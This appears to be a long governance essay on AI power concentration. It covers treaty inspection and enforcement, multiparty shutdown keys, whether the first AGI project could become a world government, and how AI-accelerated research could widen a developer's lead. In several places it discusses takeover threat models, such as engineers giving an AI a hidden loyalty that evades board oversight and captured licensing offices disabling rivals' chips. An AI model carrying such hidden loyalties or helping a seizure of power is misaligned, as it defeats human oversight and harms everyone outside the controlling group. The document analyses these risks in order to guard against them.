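Inspectors in North Korea detected a problem almost at once, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. In 1992 the inspectors found that their plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration. When the agency asked in February 1993 to see two suspicious sites, North Korea refused and soon announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that year, thirteen years after the refusal.

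Governments can also act much faster than the agency would like. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites too. The agency had no say in either decision. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, so inspectors knew less about its uranium than before.

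The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still has a better record than these cases suggest. Scher and colleagues note that it has 191 parties and that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea built them after leaving. They think AI needs a stricter agreement, because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. Their draft would bind the two leading powers, whereas the nuclear treaty leaves the strongest states almost free of inspection. An AI treaty that copied this exemption would do little against a coup in a leading state.

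Thirteen years is also far too long for AI. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that take years to build, but the draft treaty would leave working AI chips in place for permitted uses. A government that expelled the inspectors could use those chips to start a banned training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, in which case a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it partly because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

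### Too weak to stop a state, or worth seizing

A treaty body that can only inspect and report may therefore fail against a rogue state. It might even help the rogue state, because the states that obeyed the treaty would have stopped their research while the rogue state continued.

The obvious remedy is to let the body act by itself. Sastry and colleagues discuss building enforcement into the chips, though not all of them necessarily support the idea. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a digital licence. An authority could then shut down an illegal project remotely, without sending soldiers, and the violator could not benefit from months of hesitation, as North Korea did.

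But the same authority could shut down any other data centre. If armies, banks and police forces came to depend on AI, a small group in the licensing office could disarm every country except the one it favoured. It would need few accomplices because the chips would shut down on command, whereas Bostrom's surveillance system would have needed officers to make arrests. The body would have no army of its own, so it might still look like a treaty body on paper, but it could become a de facto world government as soon as somebody captured it.

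Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling compute could centralise power, that monitoring could invade people's privacy, and that inspectors could leak commercial and military secrets. The controls might not work for long, because chips and algorithms improve, some small specialised models are dangerous, and countries have a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply.

One proposal for governing computing power is to leave small-scale computing alone, use technology that protects privacy, and control compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Governments would also review the controls regularly and surround them with legal safeguards. Most of this would make a treaty body less attractive to seize. However, leaving small-scale computing alone is hard while better algorithms keep making small computers more capable. A treaty that followed this advice would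 have to restrict research on algorithms, or its limits would gradually stop mattering.

Restricting research also creates a political danger. The engineers whom governments would interview and track are the ones best able to discover whether a president's AI is secretly loyal to him. A president who wanted to silence them could accuse them of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is much more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence first, and that if it remained under human control, between one and ten people might control it. A halt would give everyone else time to set up better institutions. This argument against an unregulated race is strong if one company pulls far ahead, but weaker if several developers stay close together. It also shows only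 that the powers in the draft might be safer than having none, not that they would be safe.

### Dividing inspection, judgement and enforcement

Supporters of a treaty body can reply that nobody has to hold all of these powers. One organisation could inspect data centres, an independent panel could decide whether a country had broken the rules, and states could carry out the penalties. A group that captured the inspectors could hide or invent a violation, but it could not punish anybody. If it captured the panel instead, it could issue a false verdict, but the inspectors could publish their evidence and governments could refuse to act on the verdict.

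The same idea could apply to the chips. Sastry and colleagues mention multiparty control, in which several parties must agree before a risky training run can start. A treaty could require the same agreement before a shutdown. Suppose three bodies each hold a digital key. Each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a small group's control and a 20 per cent chance of refusing to take part in a justified shutdown (both figures are invented).

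| Keys needed for a shutdown | Chance that the group obtains enough keys | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 99% |
| Two of three | 3% | 90% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two keys instead of one would make misuse much less likely and justified action only slightly less likely. Requiring all three would make misuse almost impossible, but the body would fail to act nearly half the time when action was justified. A careful design could therefore make the dilemma much milder, though it would not remove it.

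These figures assume that the three bodies would be captured or refuse independently of one another, which may be too optimistic. If all three used AI from the same company, a single hidden loyalty in that AI could hand over all three keys at once. One powerful state might also bribe or threaten all of them. The bodies would need different staff, funding and AI systems, and preferably offices in countries that distrust one another.

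Scher and colleagues divide power differently, giving the United States and China each a veto on their Council so that neither could turn the technical body against the other. But the Council must also approve surprise inspections, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. The agreement would then be least able to act in the two countries where a seizure of power could do the most harm. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to watch the other with satellites and other intelligence, and inspectors would already be inside the declared data centres. If an American or Chinese usurper threw them out, the other country would at least know that something was wrong.

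What happened next would depend on that country's willingness to risk a war. Dividing the powers leaves force with the states, so a treaty body could enforce its rules only as far as its strongest members were willing to go. Its main advantage over rivalry between blocs is that governments would have better evidence and would have agreed beforehand on what it meant. It could also detect a project while it was small enough for sanctions to make a difference. Neither advantage would help if the leading states wanted to race, or to build AGI together.

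### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Scher and colleagues admitted in November 2025 that governments did not have the political will for their treaty. The following year brought a good deal of diplomacy, most of it without legal force. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for global cooperation in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He and Sam Altman of OpenAI also briefed the UN Security Council that month, according to the Associated Press. The Council could issue a binding order on AI, but the United States could veto it, and President Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

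The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Their trade negotiators held a first dialogue on AI in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit still produced no formal AI agreement.

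The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the United States and China would share methods of testing AI and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. It is unclear whether that round took place.

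Trump and Xi discussed AI in person when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, reports that China's account said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

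Even a binding version of this promise would not prevent an AI-enabled coup, because a president who personally ordered his robots to surround the parliament would have kept a human involved. The rule would have to require the involvement of several people from institutions that the president did not control.

An incident channel is useful because a government that received a quick explanation might not mistake an accident for an attack. Military contacts have also grown. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. But the channel gives neither country a right to enter the other's data centres, and it works only if the government with the problem decides to report it,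 which someone seizing power would not do.

In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more forceful measure. Their bill would ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and create a federal agency to oversee the technology, Common Dreams reports. If it became law, American courts could enforce it against American companies. It would not bind China, and Trump would probably veto it.

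On 16 November the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Washington think tank had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The American limits were the only measure of that autumn that could already be enforced, and they were one country's rules rather than an international agreement. The United States can punish companies that break them, which shows that compute controls can be enforceable.

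But the United States wrote the rules to stay ahead of China, and no inspector checks what it does with its own chips. China's Commerce Ministry says the rules violate understandings between the two presidents and has threatened countermeasures. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to limit China's computing power by refusing to sell it chips, and a future treaty body will have two supply chains to watch.

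## The argument that the first AGI project could become a world government

States that built AGI together, or a single state or company that built it alone, might create a world government without meaning to. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, who also worked on "AI-Enabled Coups", argue this in *AGI and World Government*, which Forethought published in January 2026. They call the note work in progress and say they hold its recommendations weakly. They claim only that the chance of an accidental world government makes the recommendations more attractive, not that they are best overall.

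### How a project would become a government

The argument assumes that alignment works, so the AGI reliably follows its instructions, but someone still has to write them. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement would give the final say to the project's governing board, which would rule on unclear cases and could change the instructions. The board would then control the AGI and the systems that came after it.

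The next premise is a large intelligence explosion. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar admit this is speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the project still needs from outsiders. For example, a project that had to import new chips every month would have to stay on good terms with its suppliers.

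Unless other countries acted quickly, the board would at that point decide what happened to the rest of the world. It could give power back, perhaps by publishing the model weights or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a board can have legal authority over an AI without controlling it. The engineers who train the AI could give it a hidden loyalty, and board members might not know enough to find it. The project could still become a world government in that case, but an executive or a few engineers would run it instead of the board.

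Most arguments about world government assume that people can choose whether to have one. Caplan advised them to refuse. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right, states that refused might still end up under a world government run by whoever built AGI first. People would then have to decide who controls the project before it succeeded. The founders might not realise that the project's charter could become a world constitution, since research charters usually cover budgets and patents.

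The first AGI project could become a world government only if the intelligence explosion is large and nobody stops it. If competitors caught up within months, no project would rule the world, and countries that had merged their projects would have needlessly given up the protection that competition provides. Other states might also use sabotage or a treaty to keep any project from getting so far ahead. The argument describes what might happen if those states failed, so it does not show that a world government is inevitable.

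### Four kinds of project

| Who runs the project | Legitimacy | Feasibility | Risk of autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | Low, because it answers mainly to large shareholders | High at first, because companies already lead in AI | High if its government fails to step in |
| One government | Higher at home, but foreigners have no vote | High for the leading state | High, because one leader may control everything |
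| A coalition of democracies | Several electorates have a say, but most of the world does not | Moderate, because the leading state must accept some limits | Lower, because members can oppose one another |
| A UN-led project | Highest | Low, because the leading state would give up a lot of power | Disputed, because authoritarian governments would have a say |

A company is the least likely of these to become a world government, because its own state has an army and can monitor the company and take it over. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company would also be the worst suited to the job, since corporate rules have not been designed or tested for governing political power. If the AGI obeyed the chief executive, he could become a dictator. Even if it obeyed the company's governance rules instead, he might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders, or ignore both. MacAskill and Hadshar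 expect the state to step in before this happens, but in a hurry and without allies.

A government project would have more legitimacy, but one elected government may not provide much democratic control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. He also notes that an American project, even under full democratic control, would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's population.

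MacAskill describes his preferred coalition in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would pay for the project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and agree not to train the most advanced models outside it. Other countries, including China, could join later with fewer rights.

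He expects several democracies to be safer than one. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and each member would demand checks for fear of being dominated by the others. But the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle everyday matters alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim as giving other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. One of these would be whom the AI may obey, and the draft treaty suggests a rule against loyalty to any single country or person. If Verrin had built its AI under such a treaty, its president could have run the project day to day but would have needed allied votes to make the AI obey him.

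The coalition would be democratic but not very representative. Fewer than one in ten of the world's people live in its nine founding countries, which do not include democracies such as France and India. MacAskill concedes this is unjust, but thinks the only feasible alternative may be one country making every decision. Allies might persuade the United States to share power by offering money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or by threatening to withhold chip-making machines. He admits such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and they could lose all their power.

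A UN-led project would represent more people and be more likely to include China, but it would be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments. MacAskill and Hadshar think that the United States would reject full global democracy and that pushing hard for it could lead the Americans to go ahead alone.

They also think including everyone would add little to the variety of moral views among decision-makers. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to count moral views, since many people share the same ones, but it is a poor measure of protection from abuse, because the billions of people left out would have no vote to defend themselves with.

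### What the survey found

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that global democracy would increase the risk of authoritarian rule. They say that in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports the original survey, gives 31 per cent as the median for all 24 countries, not the figure for likely members, and does not include the 64 per cent figure. Pew surveyed about 31,000 adults in 2023 and counted anyone who approved of military rule, a strong leader free from interference by parliament or the courts, or both. Support ranged from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India.

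MacAskill and Hadshar's figures could still be right if they weighted countries by population. A median counts every country equally, but India has roughly two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would contribute about 35 percentage points to a weighted average. Their lower figure is also plausible, since The Independent reports Pew's results as 32 per cent for the United States and 37 per cent for Britain. The match between that figure and the median for all 24 countries may be a coincidence.

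Pew Research Center's survey is only weak evidence about who should run an AGI project. In the likely member countries of Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, a quarter or more of people considered rule by a strong leader a good form of government. But few people anywhere seemed eager to abandon democracy. When asked what would improve their democracy, no more than 1 per cent in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. The survey also asked people about their own countries rather than the world, and a small group with an obedient AI would not need public support. A better reason to prefer democracies is that their voters, courts and legislatures can still remove a leader who tries to misuse the project.

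### Whether temporary rules would end

MacAskill and Hadshar want the project's first rules to expire after a fixed number of years. Nobody knows how to design a good world government for a world with superintelligence, and people might design a better one after more thought and with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

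The precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes under temporary rules that guaranteed it a majority. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent rules later. The permanent rules took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to transfer management away from an American company.

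But both sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading later influence for control over the early decisions. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to accept that trade. The United States also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. A project with superintelligence might need nothing from its partners by the time it had to renegotiate. If the intelligence explosion took months, a deadline five years after AGI would come far too late for anyone to enforce.

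Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent. Bostrom describes how Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. In 1946, once the bomb worked, the United States cut Britain off from the technology they had developed together. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. A partner shut out of an AGI project might not be able to build its own AGI, because the project could stop it.

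### How outsiders might respond

If a single state were close to building superintelligence, other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that these threats would be less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole supply chain for chips. A coalition therefore gives its members more power to restrain each other but leaves outsiders less able to restrain the coalition. This is worthwhile only if the members' own checks hold, because if a small group captured the coalition, the countries best placed to resist would already be inside it.

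Countries that expected the project to rule them might act before it succeeded, by stealing the model weights, neglecting safety to catch up, or attacking data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the project to give non-members large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models would receive cheap access to some of the project's AI and a share of its profits, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

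The offer might not satisfy a great power. MacAskill would reserve a tenth of the project's equity for countries that follow the rules, with half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the United States. China could buy more by joining, but it would not be a founder. A more serious problem is that a project with a decisive advantage could break its promise about sovereignty without fear of punishment. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it gained that advantage.

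MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although Forethought calls one Taiwanese chipmaker irreplaceable for now. The coalition would then depend on a country with no founding vote, and China could hurt the project by cutting Taiwan off.

### Whether one project creates the danger

A coalition project would concentrate AI in one organisation to prevent an autocrat from controlling it. Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered a similar step, merging all Western projects, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They judged that the merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they were very unsure.

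Competing companies have the skill and the motive to expose hidden loyalties in each other's systems. They also have to sell their best AI to stay in business, so more people can use it. A single project would lose both protections and work more closely with the American government. Its founders could require it to sell access or publish its risk assessments, but it could later reverse these policies. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough, and they asked what would make a very powerful project keep obeying its checks and balances.

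They expected some benefits of a merger to be smaller than they appear. Western developers would race each other less, but China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan. Regulation could also slow a race between Western companies without merging them. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, argues that people should worry about a single project reaching AGI first and using it to dominate the world, but doesn't claim they should necessarily try to stop it. It accepts that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, since separate developers might find it harder to agree on safety standards.

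Hadshar co-wrote both "AGI and World Government" and this warning against a merger, and the two are consistent. A coalition is safer than a company or a single state if one project is going to dominate the world anyway, but merging several projects that can keep pace with each other could create that dominant project. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but concentration of power is one of his main hesitations when he compares such a project with well-regulated private development.

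### Bostrom's alternative: shareholders everywhere

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies, which would sell shares to people and governments all over the world, even governments that compete with the United States. Any one country would perhaps be limited to 20 per cent. He calls this "open global investment" and says it is close to the present arrangement. The host government would regulate safety and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. The company could also put data centres in several countries to make them harder to seize.

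Bostrom expects this to be quicker to set up than an international organisation, since company law already exists and private investors could provide the money. It would also give powerful people in many countries a financial reason to oppose a government takeover. A rival state that owned part of the leading company would have less to gain from sabotaging it. Bostrom accepts that this would not be enough to make China abandon its own projects today, although it might make China race less urgently.

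Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and owning shares does not necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If the founders held all the thousand-vote shares, and these made up 1 per cent of the total, they would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer voting rights to be widely spread, but ordinary company law does not require this.

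Foreign investors would have some legal protection. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the American constitution requires fair procedure and compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue. But compensation would not restore shareholders' votes. After gold was found in the Black Hills, the United States seized them from the Sioux in 1876 and 1877, violating a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Shareholders who lost control of superintelligence would be in a similar position, assuming the courts still had any power over the people who took it.

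Critics on the forum LessWrong asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom replied that both the company and its host government would have to approve any major step, while a government project would need only the government's approval. Requiring both approvals protects people as long as the company and the government are independent. But Bostrom also expects AI to develop faster than officials can write regulations, so the government might need to place its own people inside the company or even become its partner. Working that closely would make it easier for a president and a chief executive to plot together.

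Bostrom does not say whether there should be one company or several. If governments helped a single company and held back its competitors, it could gain the same kind of lead that worries MacAskill and Hadshar, though it would have shareholders instead of member states. Several companies could watch and restrain one another, but each would find it harder to pause for safety while the others were close behind. They would protect people from a seizure of power only while none of them could get far ahead of the others.

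## Whether one AI developer or state could outrun all rivals

If one company or bloc gets far enough ahead of the others, it can ignore them and become the single dominant power, even if nobody wanted a world government. People who trust rival blocs to check each other assume that leads will stay small, while people who worry about who controls the first AGI project think one lead might become decisive. Leads have been short in recent years, but AI was not yet doing most of the research, and leads could grow if it does.

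### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because most tests become too easy within one to three years. By this score, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead after GPT-4's was that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months.

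These figures show how long each model led, not how far ahead it was. Other evidence suggests the gaps between companies were small. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026) reports ratings from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 the top four companies, all American, were within 22 points of each other, which means voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53 per cent of the time.

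Epoch AI found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Someone who seized power with a closed model might therefore face opponents whose AI was only a few months behind, if those opponents had the chips to run it.

The gap between countries is larger and has never closed. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Frequent changes in which American company leads would do little to protect foreigners from an American president who controlled all of those companies.

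Public scores may also understate a lead, because outsiders can usually test only what a company has released. If one company released its models a month after finishing them and another waited four months, public scores would misstate the gap between them by three months. A company that wanted to outrun its rivals might stop releasing its best models, although it would lose the income from them. Public tests also miss what may matter most, which is how much AI is speeding up the development of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that only evidence from inside the companies can show this.

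### How AI could speed up AI research

A developer can improve its AI by using more chips or by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. If AI helps find better algorithms, each new model can help researchers produce the next one sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

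Progress might not keep speeding up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose every new model doubles the research a company can do. If each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, each round takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much research, each round takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. The first round might take 12 months, the second nine and the third a little under seven. In theory, an infinite number of rounds would fit into four years. Some physical limit would stop this in practice, but AI could improve enormously first.

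Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which of these cases is closer to the truth. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the result has to be more than one:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1 per cent
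- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They put the first quantity at about one, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they found from Epoch's index that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, so an improvement of about 15 per cent adds one point. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, which is enough to find the next point.

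The second quantity is the hardest to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and his co-authors think the survey probably overstated the gain, so the true figure may be even lower.

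But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Progress could also speed up before AI does all the research. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking this possibility.

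### What could slow it down

Researchers test their ideas for improving AI by running experiments, which use a lot of chips. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models 10 per cent. A million AIs doing research with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. But some improvements need few experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that techniques for getting more out of a model after its main training, for example, could advance quickly if AI supplied the ideas.

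Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Some of the most important algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so a developer that stopped adding chips might soon run out of useful discoveries. Making more chips requires factories, and data centres need land, electricity and political permission. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

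Data could be another limit. Some researchers think most of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data, some of which people have to produce. Others think algorithms mostly help developers get more out of the data they already have, in which case a shortage would matter less.

AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take ten days each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The whole job then takes just over ten days instead of twenty, so it is less than twice as fast. Some steps can also be sped up only so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's power can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress may come in spurts that stop when the easy improvements run out.

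They also think AI is more likely to advance rapidly in narrow fields first, especially ones where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. An AI that was excellent at speeding up training code might still be mediocre at planning a coup or running a ministry. This may be less true of hacking, since a computer can often check whether a break-in worked.

### What companies and outsiders have measured

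Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. It rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and says Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction for more than 90 per cent of the work, but none was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the measure from internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

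The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about a third faster. Anthropic's other figures have similar problems. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before they had AI, but admitted that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, argued that on standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

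The best evidence so far comes from a report METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and examine internal data from mid-August to late October, including test results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

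Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's model development has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this figure on Anthropic's own index of test results, and gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the improvement to the use of AI in research, but said this share was very uncertain.

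A faster pace could have had other causes. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the spring jump in Anthropic's models might be a fluke, a catch-up after a slow period, or the result of using an unusually large amount of computing for one model. METR, whose data covered a longer period, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it could not rule out that progress had been unusually slow before. Its index also consisted of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

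Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR, which had seen the private evidence, said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

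METR employs Cunningham and one of his eight co-authors. Its report is compatible with their calculation, because progress can double in pace while a company keeps adding people and chips, and still slow down if the company stops. More worryingly, METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, although it warned that it might have missed one. Anthropic's researchers also described "signs of life" from AI that might soon make important contributions by itself.

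Some Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The company as a whole sped up far less, so either the employees overestimated or something else, such as waiting for experiments, limited its speed. METR's report also provides little evidence about whether Anthropic was pulling ahead of its rivals, since other companies may have sped up just as much.

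### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its only rival, and both progress at the same rate. The leader then builds AI that makes its research ten times as fast. The rival builds the same AI three months later.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap, in months of work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
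| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 43 | 13 | 30 |

If AI progress became ten times as fast, a rival that was never more than three months behind would end up facing technology that would once have taken it two and a half years to develop. China's average lag of seven months would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead would equal a little under six months.

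The gap would be smaller if the rival could steal or copy the leader's methods, or if the leader's burst of progress soon ended. If each developer sped up for only one month and then returned to the old pace, the gap would rise to 12 months' worth of progress, stay there for two months, and fall back to three after the rival's burst. The leader would then have about two months to use its advantage.

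Other governments would have to respond in that time, and they would not necessarily become any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological and political changes of the past century happening ten times as quickly. The Manhattan Project would go from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima in about three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People who thought no faster than before would in effect be awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

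If allies took three months to agree on sanctions, the project would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. AI advisers could help them analyse the situation, but a parliament would still have to meet and vote.

### Turning better AI into industrial power

A developer with the best AI still needs chips to run it. If its algorithms are three times as efficient as a rival's but the rival has three times as many chips, much of its advantage may disappear. The developer also needs factories, machines and raw materials to build anything with its ideas.

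Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. AI and robots could change this, because a country could use its output to build more workers, which would in turn produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, and a country that started ahead would pull further ahead.

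Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, they do not trade, and k is 0.05. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight, and 11 times after nine. At ten years the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it can apply only until some resource runs out. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

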